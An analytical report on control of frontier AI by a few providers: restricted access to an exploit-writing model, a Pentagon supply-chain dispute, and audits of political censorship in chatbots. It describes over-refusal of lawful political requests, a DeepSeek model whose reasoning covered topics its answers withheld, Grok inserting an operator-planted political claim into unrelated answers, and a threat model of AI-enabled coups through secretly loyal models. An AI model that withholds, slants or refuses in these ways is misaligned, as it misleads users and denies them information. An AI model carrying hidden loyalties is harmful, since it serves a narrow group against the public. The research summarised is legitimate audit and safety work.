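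Credits help safety researchers pay for their requests but do not exempt them from the usage rules. To test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it for the same things an attacker would. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. They also suggested that independent reviewers decide who qualifies, so that a company could not admit only friendly researchers.

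All three companies decide appeals against their own bans. Having so many users makes it difficult to hear each appeal carefully. If a provider with 500 million users wrongly banned one in 10,000 of them each year, 50,000 people a year would have good grounds for appeal.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: Apple; the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports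 open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits and priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, reading ten million tokens of code would cost $250. Most software companies could afford the many passes a thorough search would take, but the obstacle for them was getting admitted.

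In June Anthropic began admitting about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, and added industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This brought the total to about 200, although Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

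The argument for a head start is that people repair software slowly. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in a program and its maker can fix 100 a week. If attackers get the model on the same day as the maker, they can still choose among 900 flaws a week later. If the maker gets the model ten weeks before attackers do, it can fix all the flaws in that time, though its customers must also install the updates. The early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said the new bottleneck was checking and repairing them.

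Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, a response published on the day of the announcement. The restriction could only be temporary, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic widened access sooner than it had suggested it could. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards for general use. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard. A bypass was reported within days, and that report led to the government's suspension order.

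The two-tier arrangement has continued. The unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, lists a public Fable 5.1 from September and a Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. Fable's extra safeguards cover high-risk requests in the life sciences as well as cybersecurity.

### Was the danger real?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was boasting about a model that others could not evaluate for themselves.

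Some outsiders could use Claude Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was significantly better than earlier models at simulated cyberattacks with many steps. In one simulation, called Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model tested failed all ten.

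Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons showed the two models as equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos.

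The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic was giving away a great deal of computing time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much of it. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

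Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide release would force companies to fix software much faster. Those conclusions support delaying wide release by some months, but they don't settle who should decide who gets access in the meantime.

### The price of choosing

The launch partners included five of the six companies that Britain's competition authority had warned about in 2024, all but Meta. These five had a good claim to be there, because billions of people use their software. But the partners also included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products and could improve them with a tool their smaller rivals could not buy. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a policy institute that takes the danger seriously, described the first stage as access for "a few major technology companies".

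Anthropic explained its general test for admission but did not publish a scoring system or offer rejected applicants an appeal. A regional hospital supplier whose software serves two million people would not know whether it was rejected because of its size, its security or its late application. Publishing the full criteria might help an attacker pose as a suitable applicant, but an outside panel could review refusals without disclosing the criteria.

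Restricted access also limits who can check a provider's claims. The AI Security Institute is independent of Anthropic, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to test the model before general release. Companies that want to stay in the programme have a reason not to criticise it, although the curl maintainer did.

Gatekeeping by a few providers also makes the most dangerous models easier to oversee, because a regulator can inspect five companies but could hardly inspect thousands of people running copies of the same model. The drawback, as the June suspension showed, is that officials can also cut off users worldwide through one company. The rules officials apply and the courts' power to check them therefore matter as much as the number of providers.

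### A provider refuses the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

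In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In a memorandum, the Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

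On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. The Pentagon then applied the label under two laws. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* notes that no other American company had ever received it. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

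### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy and denied it a fair hearing. The Pentagon's conduct did not suggest a real fear of sabotage, since it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services and kept negotiating a contract after the designation. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she struck down the designation made under the narrower law and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

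On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the broader law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job, whatever their motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it trained every new version of Claude and could build its limits into the next one. Katsas called the fear that it would do so reasonable, in a passage quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

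Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulation" in the law as covering deception, because the law lists it alongside acts such as sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October. Congress may change the law first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary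 Judgment* (2026) describes a provision in a defence bill that would forbid the label for American companies that merely decline contract terms.

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about accountability. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that elected leaders and their officials should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology is a risk even if it means no harm. But a government can avoid that risk by buying elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Competition had already limited Anthropic's power over the Pentagon, and the label also punished Anthropic for using the power it had.

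### When one group has much stronger AI

Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also central to a more extreme worry about exclusive access. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch citizens, carry weapons and run offices, and those people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their argument has three premises:

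1. AI will become able to do the work of the soldiers, officials and experts whose cooperation a coup now needs.
2. A small group could control such AI. It might openly make the systems loyal to its leaders, hide a secret loyalty in their training, or keep the most powerful abilities to itself.
3. Existing checks, such as laws, rival institutions and disobedient staff, might not stop that group in time.

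The leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officers could have exclusive access to an AI system. Such access matters most where AI surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy or cyberattack. A company with the only such system could hire it out to one side in a conflict or use it to defeat its own rivals.

Today's leads in AI look short. Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely, and the best open-weight models trail them by months. But a lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company is six months ahead and its unreleased model lets it work three times as fast as its rivals. After a year it would be two and a half years ahead, measured at the rivals' pace. Rivals could narrow the gap through distillation or by hiring the company's staff, but a model is harder to copy if the company never releases it.

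Software also cannot occupy a capital or build an army of robots by itself. A laboratory would need factories, weapons and electricity, and most laboratories rent their data centres from companies that could switch them off. A president who commands an army and replaces its soldiers with obedient machines faces fewer of these obstacles. The argument is more convincing about governments than about companies acting alone.

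The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world, which is also somewhat reassuring. But an atomic bomb could not govern a country or find dissidents, so this history is weak evidence about whether a government could use AI against its own citizens.

Giving everyone the strongest models would also give them to criminals. Davidson and colleagues instead recommend that several institutions share access to powerful capabilities, that developers train models to refuse help with coups, and that outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties. A programme like Glasswing follows part of this advice by spreading access beyond the company that developed the model, but that company still chooses the members.

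Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon would make it somewhat harder for a government to seize power. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". People who agree with those limits may still dislike depending on one executive to keep them, because a successor could drop them and a rival could sell the same service without them.

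### Models that stay inside the company

The Glasswing partners had access to Mythos Preview, but a company could instead restrict its strongest model to its own staff. It might do so because it thought the model unsafe to release or because it wanted to stay ahead of its rivals.

Either way, customers would use weaker models while the company used its best one for research, and outsiders would have much less chance to discover what that model could do.

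A model that only a company's employees could use would need outside inspection more than one on sale, because it would not have thousands of customers finding its faults and competitors measuring its strengths. A regulator would have to ask for the test results, send its own testers into the company and learn how much research the model was doing there.

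## How a model can be made to withhold information, and what audits find

Someone with permission to use a model may still get an incomplete answer. Suppose a student asks a chatbot what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters around Tiananmen Square. The chatbot might reply vaguely because its training data contained little about the killings, because post-training rewarded it for avoiding the subject, or because a separate program removed a good answer before the student could read it.

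Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe these three points of control and argue that the methods developers use to stop models from giving dangerous answers work just as well for suppressing facts and opinions. The table follows their comparison of cost, access and depth, and its last column adds how likely a user is to notice.

| Point of control | Cost | Who can use it | Depth of the change | Would a user notice? |
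|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Very high | The developer | Fundamental, because the information never enters the weights | Rarely, since the result looks like ordinary ignorance |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Anyone with the weights, enough compute and skilled engineers | Lasting, though later training can reverse it | Usually if the model refuses, often not if it slants the answer |
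| Controls while the model runs | Negligible to moderate | Whoever operates the service | Superficial, because the weights stay the same | Usually if a filter blocks the answer, rarely if a hidden instruction shapes it |

A government needs none of this access itself if it can give orders to the company that has it.

### Filtering the training data

A political filter works like the filters that remove duplicates and harmful content. The simplest kind deletes pages that come from listed websites or contain listed words. A more advanced kind uses another model to classify pages by whether they express a certain view.

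The filter is cheap, but it has to run before training. A developer that wanted to remove an event from a finished model that cost $50 million to train would have to pay for the training run again. Even if a filter catches 99 per cent of 100,000 pages that mention an event, the model still trains on the other 1,000. A chatbot with web search can also look up what was filtered out of its training data.

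*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European language model filtered its Russian-language data, partly by topic, to reduce the influence of Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages mostly repeat the state's position. Many people would approve of that aim, but a government could use the same technique to remove criticism of itself from training data. Users can find out about this filter only because the developers disclosed it.

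In China, the state pushes companies to filter their data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the internet regulator's summary of a campaign it ran from April to July 2025. According to the summary, the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for its web crawlers.

### Post-training and the Chinese rules

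During post-training, a developer can make a model avoid a topic by adding examples of polite refusals, choosing human raters who share the developer's views, or changing the written guidelines that some companies use in place of raters. Ball and Hackemann consider guidelines the most flexible method, because rewriting them takes less work than collecting new ratings. The information usually stays in the weights, but the model no longer gives it when a user asks in the ordinary way.

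China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before release, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed registration in 2024.

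Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator requires providers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". Providers reportedly also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these, or 2,500 to 5,000, concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Independent auditors of Chinese models have mostly used a few hundred prompts.

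Under such rules, a provider risks a penalty or losing its service if it answers a forbidden question, but risks little by refusing a harmless one. A cautious company will therefore tend to refuse more than the law requires.

### Hidden instructions and filters

The operator of a chatbot usually puts instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. These set out what role the model should play and what it should avoid, and most users never see them. The operator can change them in minutes without retraining the model.

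The other control at this stage is a separate filter. Ball and Hackemann recount that in 2024 Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping, which the service then replaced with a refusal. Reporters have described the same behavior in DeepSeek. These users noticed because they saw the text disappear. If the service had checked the answer before displaying it, they would have seen only the refusal.

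The best-known changes to a system prompt were made to Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of their questions. One had asked for a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change broke its policies and bypassed its review process. The company promised more checks but did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

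xAI had given a similar explanation in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. That earlier case was closer to withholding information, because users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In July, after an update that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update to the software around the model.

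Ball and Hackemann treat the changes to Grok as Musk's attempt to make it reflect his politics, and Musk had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked. xAI said an employee made the May change without permission. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, but in either case one short piece of text changed Grok's answers across a large social network within hours. People noticed because the instruction also affected answers to questions about baseball. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months.

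xAI has since published Grok's system prompts. Other companies could do the same, although users would still have to trust that the published text was the one in use.

### Refusals and omissions about political figures

Auditors seldom have access to a company's training data, rewards or hidden instructions, so they ask a model many questions and study the answers. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They distinguish "hard censorship" (an explicit refusal, an error message or a stock reply) from "soft censorship" (leaving out something important). They use the word "censorship" loosely and do not claim that the companies intended either kind.

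The team chose 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats, military figures and political scientists. They asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to "Tell me about" each person, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3 per cent were refusals, or about 5,200. The average hides large differences between providers:

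| Provider and model | When the model refused most |
|---|---|
| Yandex (YandexGPT) and Sberbank (GigaChat), Russia | In Russian, and about people born in Russia; the highest rates overall |
| Google (Gemini with its default filters), United States | About people from the United States and other developed countries; the highest rate among Western models |
| Mistral, France | In Arabic; the second-highest rate among Western models |
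| DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), China | In Arabic, and about Chinese figures |
| Baidu (Wenxiaoyan), China | No clear pattern, and few refusals about Chinese figures |
| Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT-4o), United States | In Chinese |

The form of a refusal gives a clue to its cause. Gemini and DeepSeek sometimes returned an error message, and the Russian models often repeated the same sentence word for word. Both patterns suggest a separate filter. Refusals that vary in wording more probably come from post-training. Gemini refused far less often with Google's optional filters switched off, so the filters seem to have a large effect. But the team used a different version of Gemini for each setting, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

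Omissions are harder to measure, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would include. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned, such as a certain crime a person had committed. By this measure, Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT left out the most. GPT-4o failed to mention such a crime for 9 per cent of the 310 people concerned from one group of developed countries.

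The results on omissions are weaker than those on refusals. Most of the models are Western, so the consensus is too, and a Russian or Chinese model may look evasive merely because its answers reflect different priorities. The three models with the most omissions also wrote shorter answers. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, so one person changes a model's score for this group by 11 percentage points. Still, Wenxiaoyan had few refusals and many omissions, which shows that counting only refusals can make a model look more open than it is.

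### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

A model's answer may leave information out because the model never learned it or because the model withheld it. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) found a way to distinguish the two in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles censored in China. In February and March 2025 they asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each one. They also asked it to comment on 20 topics unlikely to be sensitive in China, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

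DeepSeek blocked 12 of the 646 requests outright, four with an error message and eight with an empty reply. In another 72 cases, or 11 per cent, the reasoning covered the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. This happened most often with questions about the legal system, politics and history, and never with those about technology or the environment. Many of the 72 topics involved criticism of the government or calls for people to act together.

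None of the 20 harmless topics lost its keywords, but that is a small sample. Even if DeepSeek dropped the keywords of harmless topics just as often, a sample this size would show no cases about 9 per cent of the time. Keywords are also a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a protest without using the word. Written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model arrives at its answer. Even so, ignorance is a poor explanation for an answer that ignores the question when the reasoning just above it discusses the topic.

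The team also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared the two models' answers. R1 used words such as "analysis", "oversight" and "law" less often than the other model, and used "innovation" and "enhance" more often. The team links the second difference to the language of the Communist Party's newspaper. The first difference fits the main finding, but "innovation" is common in business writing everywhere, so its frequent use is weak evidence of propaganda.

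Auditors can't repeat this comparison on models whose providers hide the reasoning. Hiding it makes distillation harder, but also removes one of the few ways to tell whether a model is withholding information or doesn't have it.

### Chinese and American models compared

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, and asked each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

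The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which had the lowest rate of the four, was also the only one from before the Interim Measures took effect. That is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and its university origins may also explain the difference.

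DeepSeek's refusal rate of 36 per cent is far higher than in Qiu and colleagues' results, which give 13 per cent when their 72 off-topic answers are added to the 12 blocked requests. Both teams tested DeepSeek in Chinese in 2025, but they asked different questions and counted refusals differently. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the questions used to measure it.

One way round this problem is to change only one detail of a request. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max. The team wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused when the team asked in English.

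| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the first row, because a cautious model would also refuse to help with a petition in Atlanta. In one example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in a Chinese city.

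The Chinese models also refused requests that involved organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, at 60 per cent against 33 per cent. Among requests that supported the government, organising also raised the refusal rate, from 24 to 54 per cent. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to organise.

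But the models were stricter than that pattern would predict. They refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. This was not simply because they confused criticism with organising, since three of the four labelled such criticism correctly 95 per cent of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Over-cautious companies could produce this result, but the experiment doesn't show what the companies did.

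The models refused less openly in Chinese. The gap between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 points to about 20, but 23 per cent of answers to the political requests were deflections, compared with 2 per cent in English. The model might direct the user to official channels or give heavily qualified advice instead of declining, so an auditor who counted only refusals would miss these answers.

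### When refusals disappear

A model can stop refusing without becoming more open. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. The version from April 2025 refused four of them, and two versions from February 2026 refused none. But the average score of the answers rose from 4.83 to 5, on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party talking points).

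The slant was already near its maximum in the older version, so the main change was that the newer version gave slanted answers where the older one had refused. This can leave users worse off, because someone who is refused an answer at least knows to look elsewhere. However, the finding is based on only 16 questions, scored by an AI judge. In a related test, Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

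Frank's larger test covered 46 models and compared questions about China with similar ones about the West, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in 1970. Many models seemed to treat China differently when tested with eight pairs of questions, but most of these differences vanished with 32 pairs. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 points to 9, while Baidu's Ernie went from being 50 points stricter about the West to being 74 points stricter about China. With eight questions, each answer moves the result by 12.5 points, so a journalist who tries a handful of prompts can easily get a striking result by chance.

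Four of the 38 models with usable results still showed a gap of more than 20 points. Three were Chinese and the fourth was Amazon's Nova, so a company's home country does not perfectly predict whether its model will show a gap. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no meaningful gap on these questions.

### State media in other companies' training data

A state can also influence models made by companies it doesn't control, by shaping the text those companies collect from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six linked studies, mostly about China.

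Researchers collected more than 700,000 news articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or distributed through an official app, then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training collection drawn largely from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

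The team tested the effect of such text by giving extra training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about Chinese politics, and almost 80 per cent of the time its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other articles from state-controlled media, on similar subjects and from similar dates, had a weaker effect, which makes it less likely that the scripted articles worked merely because they were in Chinese or about China.

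The team couldn't run this experiment on commercial models, so it looked for signs of the same influence. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it 3 to 10 per cent of the time, so they had probably been trained on state media text. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Readers who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. Across 37 other countries, the less free the press was, the more favourably models tended to describe the government in the national language.

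Some of the difference between languages would probably exist without state control, because people writing in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do. The training experiment handles this problem best, but it used a small model with little Chinese in its original data. Together, the studies are good evidence that state media affects Western models, but they do not establish the size of the effect.

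Developers do not have to intend this influence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on social-media posts, reports a related pattern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board leaves open whether the companies designed them that way.

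### Lawful but controversial requests

Western companies' own rules can block lawful requests too. In February 2024, the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined the policies of six leading AI systems and tested their chatbots with controversial requests. The chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of the requests, according to *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a summary of the findings on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They were also often willing to argue one side of a question but not the other, though the evidence was anecdotal.

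The think tank blamed broad and vague rules. When it updated the work in April 2025, it found that some models had become more open. In October, The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) tested eight providers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The group campaigns for free expression and tends to count a refusal as a fault, though a company might defend the same refusal as protection against harassment.

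The 40 per cent is not comparable with the 3.3 per cent that Noels and colleagues found, because they asked for a description of a public figure, which nearly every provider allows, while the think tank chose requests to test providers' limits.

### Law, safety or error

A chatbot might refuse to discuss a candidate a week before an election because a law forbids it, because the company fears spreading false information about the vote, or because a filter mistook the candidate's name for an insult. The refusal can be worded the same way in all three cases, so an auditor would need the company's written guidelines, its filter logs or testimony from its staff to find out which applies.

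The American models tested by Liu and colleagues refused 23 per cent of requests set in China and none of the identical requests set in a foreign democracy, although their developers are based outside China. The models may have absorbed this pattern from Chinese text, or learned to be careful because organising a petition in China can be dangerous for the user. Whatever the cause, it may also affect Chinese models, where it could account for up to 23 of the 62 percentage points between their refusal rates in the two settings. Chinese regulation would be the obvious candidate to explain the rest.

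Comparing models from different countries doesn't settle the matter. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that a developer's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules all at once. The result can also depend on which models are compared. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

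Audit results also go out of date. Most of the models Pan and Xu tested date from 2023, and those Noels and colleagues tested are mainly from 2024. Liu and colleagues tested much newer ones, but by the time their paper appeared in September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic had released Fable 5. A provider can also change a filter or a system prompt overnight without renaming the model.

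Some findings have nevertheless lasted across several generations of models, and these general patterns are more reliable than any one model's score. Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests about China in 2026, as in the earlier audits. Waight and colleagues also repeated their tests on the newest models available when their article came out in May 2026. They report that the results held for memorised phrases, for answers in Chinese and English, and for different countries.

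Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that cover many countries and kinds of information, and that auditors could repeat on each new model without the company's help. Repeating the tests would show when a model's behaviour changed. Ball and Hackemann also want companies to give independent auditors their training methods and data, which could show why it changed. A developer can train its model to do well on the questions in a published test, so auditors would need to keep some questions secret.

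## Whether control by a few providers would lead to censorship

Audits show that chatbots already withhold some lawful information, and a few companies run the most popular ones. Critics conclude that this concentration will lead to censorship. Whether they are right depends on how censorship is defined and on whether people can still find the information elsewhere when their chatbot won't answer.

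### Editorial choice or censorship

On the narrow view, only states can censor, so a provider that refuses a request is like a newspaper that declines an article. On this view, a law that forced a company to have its model write a speech for a candidate would itself restrict free expression. The US Supreme Court gave this position some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), reasoning that social-media companies make protected editorial choices when they apply their rules to posts. The Court did not decide whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection.

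Censorship is harder to detect in a chatbot than in a newspaper. Every reader of a newspaper gets the same edition, so critics can see what it left out, whereas a chatbot answers each person in private and only the provider sees all the answers.

Others judge censorship by its effects. If a voter asks about a corruption allegation against a minister and gets no answer, the voter loses the same information whether the minister ordered the silence or a cautious company chose it. Noels and colleagues dropped intention from their definition because outsiders can rarely establish it. But a definition based only on effects is too broad, because it would count a model as censoring the allegation even if the model had no information about it.

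Ball and Hackemann propose a narrower definition. They count suppression as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it. It would be misuse for a provider to hide the allegation to protect its contracts with the minister's department, but probably not if its filter mistook the allegation for libel. This definition seems the most useful because it can apply to a company without treating every refusal as censorship.

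The label "censorship" matters most in court. The First Amendment restricts American governments, not companies, so a user whose request a chatbot refuses usually has no constitutional claim against the provider.

### Four conditions applied to chatbots

Marciniak holds that concentration does not by itself violate anyone's rights. It is most dangerous when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and there is no effective review.

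Most chatbots meet the last two conditions. A user who gets a refusal seldom learns which rule or filter caused it. Providers hear appeals against account bans, but for a refused question they offer only a button for reporting a bad answer.

The other two conditions depend on the user. An adult with a phone can put the same question to another chatbot within a minute, but a pupil whose school has installed one assistant and blocked the rest cannot, nor can a civil servant whose department has approved only one model. Lock-in therefore affects access to information as well as cost, and the people most exposed to suppression are those whose provider someone else has chosen.

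### When an owner decides

Concentration could lead to suppression most directly if one owner's preferences reached a very large number of users. A chatbot's owner may need only one employee to add a sentence to the system prompt, whereas the owner of a newspaper chain who wants to bury a story has to persuade or replace editors, any of whom may resign and tell the public. The changes to Grok in 2025 showed how quickly such a sentence can take effect.

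Several providers also have owners powerful enough to order censorship. Elon Musk controls the company behind Grok, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. These owners can overrule other shareholders, although staff can still leak the order or resign.

The Grok episode is also evidence against this route, because users noticed the change within hours and the company reversed it. A more careful owner might avoid detection, but the slant would still reach only that owner's customers, so market share is a fair measure of the danger from this route.

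### When a government presses a few companies

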